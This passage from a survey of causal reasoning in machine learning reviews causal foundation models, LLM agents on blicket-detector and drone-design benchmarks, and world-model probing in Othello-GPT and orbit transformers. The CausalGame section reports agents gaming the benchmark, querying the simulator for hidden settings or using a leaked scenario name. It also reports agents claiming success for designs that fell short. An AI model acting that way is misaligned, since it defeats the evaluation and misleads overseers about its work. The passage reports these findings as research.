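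The researchers also varied which extra variables the methods could see, such as the confounder or a step between treatment and outcome. They also tested TabPFN, a PFN trained only for prediction, by putting its predictions into standard causal formulas. This combination had the lowest error in three of the four settings, and CausalFM had the lowest in the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausalPFN and Do-PFN, which did not receive labels for the roles of the extra variables. But it suggests that causal training has not yet removed the need for a person to choose the right formula.

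### Tests on real data

Ke and colleagues tested CSIvA on data simulated from a published model of 11 proteins in human immune cells, whose causal graph has 17 arrows. They report that CSIvA made 5 errors on this graph, compared with 9 for the best older method and 17 for an answer with no arrows. A common test of graph recovery uses real measurements of these proteins with the same reference graph. Ke and colleagues did not use those measurements, so their result shows only that CSIvA can handle a realistic graph.

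Lorch and colleagues used 5,846 of the actual measurements, most of them from experiments on single proteins. The graph predicted by the version of AVICI trained on nonlinear systems needed 16 corrections, compared with 17 for an empty graph. Its F1 was 0.27, while the three older methods that used the same information scored between 0.29 and 0.31. One method that ignored which proteins the experimenters had targeted scored 0.47. AVICI lost the clear lead it had in simulations, though Lorch and colleagues call the results inconclusive because experts dispute the reference graph and the experiments may have affected more than their intended targets. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 on this dataset, so sorting by variance would not have helped much either.

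More recent networks learn from a wider range of simulated systems. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), an introduction to the field, cites DAG-FM, which covers several kinds of causal mechanism, and FoundCause, which allows for hidden confounders. *TabCausal* (2026) trains a network across different causal environments.

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on records of smartphone sales and law school admissions. It did well on both, but the correct answers used to score it came from models fitted to the data that assumed a widely accepted causal graph, not from experiments.

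Jung and colleagues used two further kinds of test. The first combined real records with simulated effects, including data on a job-training programme with two different comparison groups. The second used three real randomised trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. The researchers asked for the treatment's effect on something measured before the treatment began, so the correct answer was exactly zero. The table gives mean squared errors, in millions for the job-training data:

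| Method | ACIC 2016 (simulated effects) | Job training, group 1 | Job training, group 2 | HIV trial | Pennsylvania bonus | Illinois bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.2 | 44 | 11 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Do-PFN | 31.5 | 373 | 81 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.125 |
| CausalFM | 23.6 | 423 | 86 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal forest (an older method) | 8.3 | 439 | 96 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
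| TabPFN with a causal formula | 1.2 | 43 | 15 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

CausalPFN beat the causal forest on five of the six datasets, which is good evidence that training on simulations can produce a useful estimator. Do-PFN, which makes weaker assumptions, did much worse than CausalPFN on the first three datasets, where the recorded features are supposed to include all the confounders.

The trials are a weaker test than they appear, because a method that always estimated zero would get a perfect score. CausalFM had very small errors on the trials but some of the largest errors on the other datasets, where the treatment does have an effect. One would expect this pattern from a network that tends to produce estimates close to zero, whatever the data.

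## Whether language model agents find causes by experiment

Networks such as AVICI and CSIvA work from data they are given. A language model agent can also choose an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next. Experiments can settle causal questions that observations leave open, but the agent has to choose informative ones, allow for chance in the results and draw the right conclusion. A low score alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

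### The blicket detector

A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Psychologists use it to study how children learn about causes. Under an "any" rule, one blicket is enough to light it, while under an "all" rule, all the blickets must be on it together. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies. Both change from game to game, so the learner can't rely on remembered facts.

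In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) used three objects and a slightly different second rule, which requires at least two blickets. There are 11 possible combinations of rule and blickets, seven under the "any" rule and four under the other. If A and B are the blickets, a learner might start by testing each object alone. Under the "any" rule, A and B each light the machine and C does not, so three tests identify both the rule and the blickets. Under the other rule, no single object lights the machine, and four possibilities remain. The learner then finds that A and B together light the machine but A and C together do not, which brings the total to five tests. Putting all three objects on the machine always lights it and reveals nothing, so an agent rewarded only for lighting the machine has no reason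 to experiment.

The researchers let 85 children aged four and five play with the machine. On average, the children first lit it within 30 seconds but went on testing for about three minutes. Of the children who had already seen one machine of each kind, 71% collected enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of those who had seen ambiguous demonstrations. The children used more tests than an ideal program, which needed about three and a half. About two thirds of the children also tried the same objects in a different order, so they may have been considering rules that the program ignored.

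In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues gave the same task to machines. Reinforcement learners with memory mastered it when training covered every possibility, but did badly on possibilities left out of training. The researchers note that there may have been too few possibilities to generalise from. Dasgupta and colleagues' agent, by contrast, had thousands of causal graphs to learn from.

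When a network learned from recordings, its score depended mainly on how much exploration they contained. It scored 0.16 out of 3 after training on recordings of random play, but 2.37 after training on recordings in which the random player had to make 15 tests before answering. Training on recordings of trained agents, which tended to answer too soon, produced scores of at most 0.74.

The paper also gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM descriptions of complete sets of results, so the models did not have to choose any tests. GPT-3 named all the true blickets but also up to seven wrong objects. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3 answered correctly in an easier case, where each of two objects was tested separately. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that LaMDA, another Google model, made little use of the evidence from the detector. The paper suggested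 that learning from such evidence may require exploring the world and may be impossible from language alone.

### Adults and newer models

According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by GX-Chen and colleagues found that later language model agents reliably identified "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. Adults show a similar bias, while young children are more open to both kinds of rule.

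Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared six models with adults who could test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. There were 51 adults and 24 trials of each model for each rule. An answer counted as correct only if it named the rule and exactly the right objects:

| Learner | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
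| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that strong models generally scored below the top human participants on the "all" rule, but the researchers had selected those participants for their perfect scores.

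Every learner did worse on the "all" rule, partly because it takes more tests to establish. Adults averaged 9.6 tests under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the other. Some models may have stopped testing too early. In the "all" trials they solved, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner used about eight tests, while GPT-5 used ten and adults eleven. But Gemini 2.5 Flash used about fourteen and still solved fewer than half of its trials, so the number of tests doesn't fully explain the results.

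The study also found that adults who watched somebody else's tests made less use of the same evidence than adults who chose their own tests. Under the "all" rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded.

By 2026, the standard task was too easy for at least one language model. Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard trial under both rules. The researchers told the model the two possible rules in advance, which should make it easier to choose tests, but the result still counts against the suggestion that models trained largely on text cannot learn in this way.

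### Trying to prove a guess wrong

Testing only cases where one's current guess predicts success is a bad way to choose experiments. It is a form of confirmation bias, which the psychologist Peter Wason studied in 1960 by asking people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two", when the rule is really "any increasing numbers". Trying 8, 10, 12 gets a yes under either rule, so it doesn't show which one is right. Trying 1, 5, 20 gets a yes only under the real rule, which shows that the guess was wrong.

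In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) turned this into a game for language models, with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. They tried 11 setups, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. In all 11, the models ran more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

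Setups that ran more tests that didn't fit their guess also found the rule more often. But confirmation bias can't be the only obstacle, because switching on reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models even though a larger share of their tests then fit the guess. A test that fits the guess can also expose a mistake if the true rule is narrower than the guess, but the hidden rules in this game were generally broad.

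The researchers then tried two remedies developed for people. In one prompt, they told the model to reverse a property of its last test. In the other, they asked it for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. Average success across the six reasoning setups rose from 42% to 56%. The models without reasoning gained little from the first prompt and did slightly worse with the second. The prompts also made most of the reasoning models write more per turn, so better tests may not explain the whole gain.

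The first prompt also helped reasoning models with a version of the blicket detector that had up to eight objects and a third possible rule. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on the tests the models had chosen in the number game when given this prompt. Without the prompt, the trained models did better on the blicket detector than untrained models, though not as well as untrained models given the prompt. The habit of looking for counterexamples therefore partly carried over to a new task.

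### Recovering a whole graph

In these games, the result of each test is certain. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) added noise in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* and asked agents to recover entire causal graphs of four to seven variables. The effects were linear, the noise was normally distributed and there were no hidden common causes. The agent first saw 15 to 50 observations. It could then set one variable at a time to a value of its choice and receive 10 to 25 new samples. It was allowed the smallest number of interventions that could settle the remaining causal directions, plus at most two.

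The main measure is F1 on directed arrows. An arrow counts as correct only if it joins the right two variables and points the right way. Suppose the true graph has six arrows and an agent draws five, three of which are correct. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/6, so its score is

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55.

The strongest method was a classical one. The statistical method PC first found links in the observations. A simple "greedy" rule then chose the variable with the most undirected links, raised its value and checked which of its neighbours changed. The precision and recall figures below are for the version with interventions:

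| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 with interventions | F1 from observations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with greedy interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 23.6% |

Random graphs score this well because the true graphs contain many arrows. Five variables form ten pairs, and six of those pairs have an arrow, so an arrow drawn at random has a 30% chance of being right. GPT-5.4 did no better than this. PC drew few arrows, but most of them were correct, while the language models made many more mistakes.

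Interventions tripled the PC algorithm's score but did not improve either language model's. The models may have chosen uninformative interventions or misread the results. Misreading is a serious possibility because they could not run their own code and had to judge effects by looking at columns of numbers. An agent with a programming environment could run PC, so these scores are weak evidence about coding agents.

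The benchmark is also small, with eight graphs at each of six difficulty levels. PC's lead of 11 points over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025), but Sonnet scored higher on the two levels with the fewest samples. Deb and colleagues present the results as a check on the benchmark, which they plan to recalibrate with sparser graphs.

### The antenna trap

Real investigators also have to deal with hidden causes and misleading records. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds these problems into a game about drones. The agent assigns armour to parts such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting one design, which the game then tests on 1,000 drones. In most of the 14 scenarios, the past records are biased towards drones that survived.

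In the antenna trap, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so a drone whose antenna breaks in a storm is safer. Most of the surviving drones therefore have damaged antennas. The records leave out the drones that were shot down with working antennas, so someone reading them might wrongly conclude that antennas need more armour.

An antenna starts with 50 points of health. If a storm does d points of damage and the antenna has armour x, what remains is

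health = max(0, 50 - d + min(3.5x, 0.8d)).

Let b be the basic chance that the enemy detects a drone. The chance falls to 0.3b if the antenna is destroyed, and otherwise rises to b + 0.75 × health/50. For example, if d is 60 and b is 0.1:

| Antenna armour | Health left | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.67 |

The best choice is therefore no antenna armour, which gives a survival rate of about 82%. An agent that doesn't know about the signals can discover this by sending out batches with different amounts of antenna armour and counting the survivors.

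A second group of scenarios contains a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference causes drone losses and is strong in the zones where drones fly low. Drones that fly low are therefore lost more often, which suggests giving them better engines, but the best design has shielding and a signal filter.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, counting different reasoning settings separately. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with calculated optima of 78% to 85%. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8%, or 65.4% at its highest reasoning setting, the same as Claude Opus 4.7. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49.0% survival.

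In two of the fourteen scenarios, conditions change after the test flights, so the agent can experiment only under the old conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 29% on these two and 74% on the other twelve. In the six antenna scenarios it averaged 79%, close to the stated optimum. Some models exceeded that optimum in certain variants, so it can't be an exact upper limit for every variant. The best agents therefore often escaped the antenna trap, and much of their overall shortfall comes from changes they had no chance to observe.

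The agents' explanations were much weaker than their designs. The language models that graded the sessions gave only 5% to 7% of them credit for causal reasoning. Credit depended on describing the hidden mechanism, and the graders agreed only moderately on which sessions earned it. An agent that learns that reducing antenna armour saves drones has learned a true fact about an intervention, even if it never mentions signals.

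Still, knowing the mechanism seems to help. Chen and colleagues compared agents whose designs had 75% to 85% survival in the test flights. Those that met all the causal criteria did 3 points better in the final trial than in the tests, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

### Where the experiments go wrong

The drone game doesn't clearly show how well agents choose experiments. When language models had to analyse ten random batches, they averaged 57.5%, so the best agents probably gained something by choosing their own. In 74% of antenna sessions, agents tried no more than two values for at least one part. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, but holding some parts fixed is sensible with only ten batches and at least seven parts.

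Chance is a clearer problem. An agent that divides its 200 drones evenly gets batches of 20. In a batch that size, a design with a true survival rate of 70% has about a 24% chance of showing 80% or more. An agent that tries many designs and picks the one with the best result will therefore often pick a lucky one. In about 10% of antenna sessions, the agent tried a nearly ideal setting but submitted a much worse one. In 39 sessions across the whole game, agents announced success for designs that fell clearly short. GLM-4.7 expected one of its designs to exceed 75% survival, but the result was 50.1%.

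Alderete and colleagues isolated the effect of chance with a blicket detector that responded to the right objects only 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes with a reliable detector but solved only 73% to 77% of the trials with this one. The model was not told that the detector could be unreliable, so it had to identify that possibility as well as account for it.

Another experiment tested how Sonnet 4.5 interprets evidence that its theory has stopped working. The machine at first required two blickets together, but after three successes it switched, without any signal, to responding to a different object alone. The model gave the right final answer in 96 of 110 trials. In 12 of the 14 failures, it answered immediately after the change, before any test could reveal it. When it did see evidence of the new rule, it was right 79 times out of 81. The model therefore interpreted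 the evidence well, and nearly all its errors came from stopping its tests too early.

### What scaffolding and code tools change

Scaffolding is software that guides a model through a task. Alderete and colleagues built scaffolding that led the model through exploring, combining, reflecting and verifying, while a second model checked for signs that the current theory no longer fitted. In a harder version of the changing machine, where the new rule required three objects together, the scaffolding raised accuracy from 80% to 100% on trials in which the model had encountered evidence of the change. In a larger follow-up experiment, the guided steps accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy on such trials, although they did not mention rule changes. The designers had programmed the second model to look for rule changes, but it mainly kept the agent from answering too early. The scaffolding gave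 no reliable benefit with the unreliable machine, although the designers had prepared it for that too.

Statistical tools did not help in the graph benchmark. When Deb and colleagues let the models call functions for correlations and independence tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 31.7% to 28.0% and GPT-5.4's from 22.9% to 18.8%. The models used their turns for these tests, intervened less and left more arrows out of their graphs.

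A full coding environment was more useful in CausalGame. Chen and colleagues ran five models in OpenCode, a framework for coding agents, and all five designed better drones than they had in a simpler setup. The average gain was 6.9 percentage points. The simpler setup already let agents analyse data in Python, so access to code alone cannot explain the gain.

The coding environment also let agents avoid experimenting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often searched the simulator's programming interface and found commands that returned the hidden settings. A separate leak revealed the scenario's name, which could give away the trap. Agents based on 13 models repeated this name in their reports in 20% to 62% of trials, and access to it raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points. Chen and colleagues fixed both leaks before collecting their main results.

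## Whether a causal model can be found inside a trained network

The agents in the drone game often designed good drones without describing the hidden mechanism, so their results don't show what model of the game they had, if any. Researchers can look for such a model inside a network because they can read and change every number it computes.

### Reading and editing activations

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a second, much simpler model that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers, such as whether a lamp in a picture is on. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information.

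But the network might not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose activations a and b both record whether the lamp is on, but the output depends only on a. A probe can read the lamp's state perfectly from b, yet changing b would not change the output. This is confounding again, because the input causes both b and the output.

The solution is again to intervene. Researchers edit an activation, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as it should if the fact were different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a probe as measuring an association and an edit as measuring the effect of an intervention. Li and colleagues, who based their definition of a world model on probes, call edits an important check.

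Probes can mislead in practice too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares them with a method that learns directly from the results of edits. One test edits how the language model Llama-2-7B represents a person's birth year and checks whether the decade it predicts moves towards the new year. The paper concludes that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to pick out features that do not respond faithfully to edits.

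### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known search for an internal model uses Othello, a game in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible openings from training, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not memorised the games.

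A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. For a probe on an untrained network, the error rate was about 26%, which is much better than chance because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. Half of the test boards could never arise in legal play.

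In a follow-up, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. With this coding, a simple linear probe was 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector to the activations in each layer was enough to change a square:

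| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to work out the legal moves. The unreachable boards are especially informative because they resemble an intervention in which somebody changes a disc by hand. The network correctly predicted the legal moves on these boards, although none had occurred in training.

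The board explains only part of the network's behavior. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often settled on the correct legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, so the network may combine the board with simpler rules that work when few squares are empty.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello task with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

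### "Causal structure" as a pattern of attention

Some papers use "causal structure" in a narrower sense. In Nichani, Damian and Lee's *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), it means which earlier position in a sequence each symbol depends on. For example, the second and third symbols might depend on the first, the fourth on the second, and the fifth on the third. These dependencies are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities that one symbol leads to another are new each time. The last symbol is random, and the network has to predict what comes after it.

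To predict the next symbol, the network must learn the graph during training and estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. It can estimate them by finding every symbol whose parent (the symbol it depends on) matches the last symbol, and counting how often each one occurs. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns this procedure if each position has at most one parent. Its first layer learns to give almost all of each position's attention to that position's parent, so one can read the graph directly from the weights.

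The proof works because a symbol's parent carries more information about it than any other earlier symbol. For example, if each symbol is 0 or 1 and matches its parent, the symbol just before it, 90% of the time, then it matches its grandparent only 82% of the time. Each training step therefore strengthens attention to the parent most. In experiments where symbols had two or three parents, different parts of the first layer each learned to attend to one of them.

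The network can learn these arrows from passive data because the task satisfies the necessary assumptions. Symbols depend only on earlier symbols, which fixes the arrows' direction, and no hidden common causes link them within a sequence. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) object in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* that in such tasks the attention pattern needed for prediction matches the true causal process by design.

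Without these assumptions, what a network attends to need not be a cause. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) extracts a causal graph from a transformer using gradients, which measure how sensitive its predictions are to each input. It reports that the gradients closely match the effect of changing the inputs directly. But this only confirms which inputs the network relies on. In the first section's example, a network that predicts Y from X will change its prediction from 0.82 to 0.18 when X changes from 1 to 0, even if a hidden Z causes both X and Y.

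### Good routes from an impossible map

A network can also represent the current state well without representing how states connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, using a true map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between a new start and destination 97% of the time.

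Vafa and colleagues show why such success can mislead. In a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. They prove that a network has the complete model if it always identifies which next moves are legal, but a network that is nearly always right may have learned very little of it.

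They therefore test longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same turns afterwards. The compression score measures how often it does. A separate distinction score measures whether the network recognises which continuations are possible from one place but not from another. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, which is an intervention on the route:

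| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate was much more accurate, so occasional random mistakes alone don't explain the network's errors.

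The scores are somewhat unfair to the networks trained on shortest routes. A turn counts as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and nothing in these networks' training would lead them to predict legal turns that go the wrong way. But the detour tests show that the gap affects performance. Varied training helped a great deal, but the random-walk network still completed only 74% of routes when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

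The same pattern appears in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both scores and handled detours, while one trained on championship games did badly. In the same paper, GPT-4 solved all the three-person seating puzzles it was given, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave different answers about what could follow from each.

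### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network uses the right model when it learns something new. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

Their measure, called an inductive bias probe, briefly trains the network on each of many small datasets for new tasks. The answers to these tasks depend only on the true state, such as the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that uses this state should then make similar predictions for similar states and different predictions for different states. The orbit network often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones.

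The researchers also trained it to predict gravitational force, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

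That comparison favours the model given the true state, because it was also given the masses. The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, so the positions alone may not have been enough to determine the force. This problem matters less for a separate test on our own solar system, where the network also predicted forces poorly after being given 1% of the true values.

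Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in Othello. Training a transformer on the game did not make its outputs on new tasks more consistent across games that led to the same board, and it made the network worse at telling different boards apart. The network tended to group boards with the same legal moves. These results are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, since a network can use the board to predict moves without relying on it when learning another task from a few examples.

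Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to its inputs. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so poorly. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions the networks could see:

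| Past positions visible | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, but its model was less mechanistic, because it apparently fitted an ellipse as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not show that either network relies on the quantities they found. Force is also easy to find in a network given two positions, because the network has to compute how the planet's velocity is changing to predict the next position.

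The two models should make different predictions after an intervention. If something knocked a planet onto a new path, a network that calculates force could predict the planet's motion from its latest two positions, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would make errors because some of those positions are from the old path. Liu and colleagues expect mechanistic models to generalise better to such unfamiliar cases, but did not test this.

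### Why narrow skill does not contradict the theorems

The theorems showing that capable agents must contain a world model assume that the agent is competent across a wide range of goals or interventions, but the taxi and orbit networks were competent only on tasks like those in training. Checking for legal turns and accurate orbits also mostly tests performance on the next step, and an agent can act optimally one step ahead without its choices revealing an accurate model.

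The theorems predict failures like the ones after detours. An agent whose choices reflect a badly wrong map must do badly on some sufficiently demanding goals. Its average score can still be high if such goals are rare in the test, as full columns are in the tall version of Connect-4. The networks trained on random walks and random games had to handle more situations and recovered more of the structure, which is consistent with this explanation.

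### From beliefs to interventions

There is less evidence that networks represent interventions as well as the current state. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studied a language model that learns a graph from a long sequence of steps between neighbouring points. Researchers copied activations from a run on one graph into a run on another. The model then favoured steps between neighbours in the first graph, including steps that had never appeared in the second sequence. It therefore uses a representation of the graph and does not just repeat steps it has recently seen. But the graph describes which points follow one another, and its links need not be causal.

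Mohammadpour and Franke came closer by training 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 weights, on groups of three symbols that gave the values of a common cause and its two effects in random order. If each effect copies the cause with probability 0.9, as X and Y copy Z in the first section, and the input so far includes only one effect, with value 1, the odds that the cause is 1 are 9 to 1. If it includes both effects and both are 1, the odds rise to 81 to 1.

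The networks had several sets of symbols, and for one set the researchers never trained them to infer the cause from both effects. The networks' estimates of the cause still shifted the right way, but with too little confidence. The researchers then found a direction in the activations that represented belief about the cause. Moving the activations along it changed the predictions for both the cause and the unseen effect, and the two predictions stayed close to the relationship required by Bayes' rule. For example, if the edit lowers P(cause = 1) to 0.7, then P(unseen effect = 1) should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

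So these networks use an internal estimate of a common cause to make predictions. But Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their set-up cannot determine the variable's precise causal role, because a causal chain through the same variable would produce identical data.

Editing a network's internal estimate of Z is an intervention on the network, and it doesn't show whether the network can represent an intervention on the world. To test that, researchers could add to the network's input that somebody had set X to 1. If the network represents Z as a common cause of X and Y, its estimate of Z should stay at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.9, as it would if X = 1 were only observed. Training only on sequences without interventions doesn't reward a network for learning this difference.

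Newer work proposes other demanding tests. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires a single edit to change the predicted course of events, not just the next prediction. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) trains transformers on cases where Y = βX + U and U is noise. Given one case (x, y), the network must predict what Y would have been if X had been x′. The noise stays the same, so the answer is y + β(x′ - x). A network could calculate this without storing U separately, so correct answers would not show which variables it represents.

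## Whether knowledge of causes governs action

An agent with a knowing-doing gap might explain that bananas do not cause migraines but give up bananas anyway. Agents also sometimes find an action that works but are wrong about why it works.

### Naming the right choice and making another

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, whose average payoffs the player does not know. Each pull gives a noisy sample of one arm's payoff. The player has to divide a limited number of pulls between learning about the arms and using the best one found so far. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule does this by giving each arm a score and pulling the arm with the highest:

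score = average payoff so far + √(ln t / N),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and N is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms the player knows little about. After ten pulls of three arms, the scores might be:

| Arm | Pulls | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Green | 0 | unknown | infinite | infinite |

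The rule picks green. If green then gives a reward of -0.2, its score falls to 1.35, and the rule picks blue next. Red has the highest average, but two pulls are too few to judge blue.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each. It gave the right arm the highest score in about 89% of steps, but pulled that arm in only 24% of those steps. In 64% of them it chose greedily, pulling the arm with the highest score among those it had already tried, and in the other 12% it pulled some other arm.

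By this definition, the greedy choice can differ from the right one only while at least one arm is untried. In the table, the greedy choice is blue and the right one is green, but once the player has pulled green, the two are always the same. Every case in the 64% is therefore a failure to try a new arm. A model that never pulls the last arm repeats the mistake at every remaining step, which raises the percentage. The mismatch is still real, and Schmied and colleagues got similar results with prompts saying that untried arms always come first.

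The model could choose well among arms it had information about. When it had to try every arm once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the UCB rule.

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of Gemma2 on their own written reasoning. After training, the share of arms that the version with 2 billion weights tried in ten-armed bandits rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for each new arm raised the share from about 50% to 70%. They conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they report training results only for the smaller models, and they measured the gap only in the version with 27 billion weights because the smaller ones had trouble calculating the scores.

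Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, measured this gap in the small model Qwen2.5-7B, using a bandit task with three arms. The original model identified the right arm in 13.7% of steps and pulled it in 41.6% of those. A version trained to draft a plan before answering questions about scientific papers identified it in 16.5% of steps and pulled it in 50.3% of those. Both models' main problem was identifying the right arm. Guessing would identify it a third of the time, so they probably often failed to produce usable scores.

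Acting greedily is sometimes the better strategy. With 20 arms and 50 pulls, Gemma2 9B and 27B did better than the UCB rule, which uses 20 pulls to try each arm once. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that language models trained to imitate UCB learned to outperform it by exploring less. The "right" arm in these experiments is the one the rule prescribes, so it may not be the best choice in a short game.

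Bandits are also a weak test of causal knowledge. Pulling an arm is an intervention, but the pulls and the payoffs have no hidden common cause, so an agent with no notion of confounding could play perfectly. Gemma2 stated but failed to use a formula for choosing arms, rather than knowledge of causes. A bandit closer to the banana example would include records of a player who could see a cause of the payoffs that is hidden from the model. It would test whether a model that recognises the confounding still copies that player's choices.

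### Beliefs and moves on a grid

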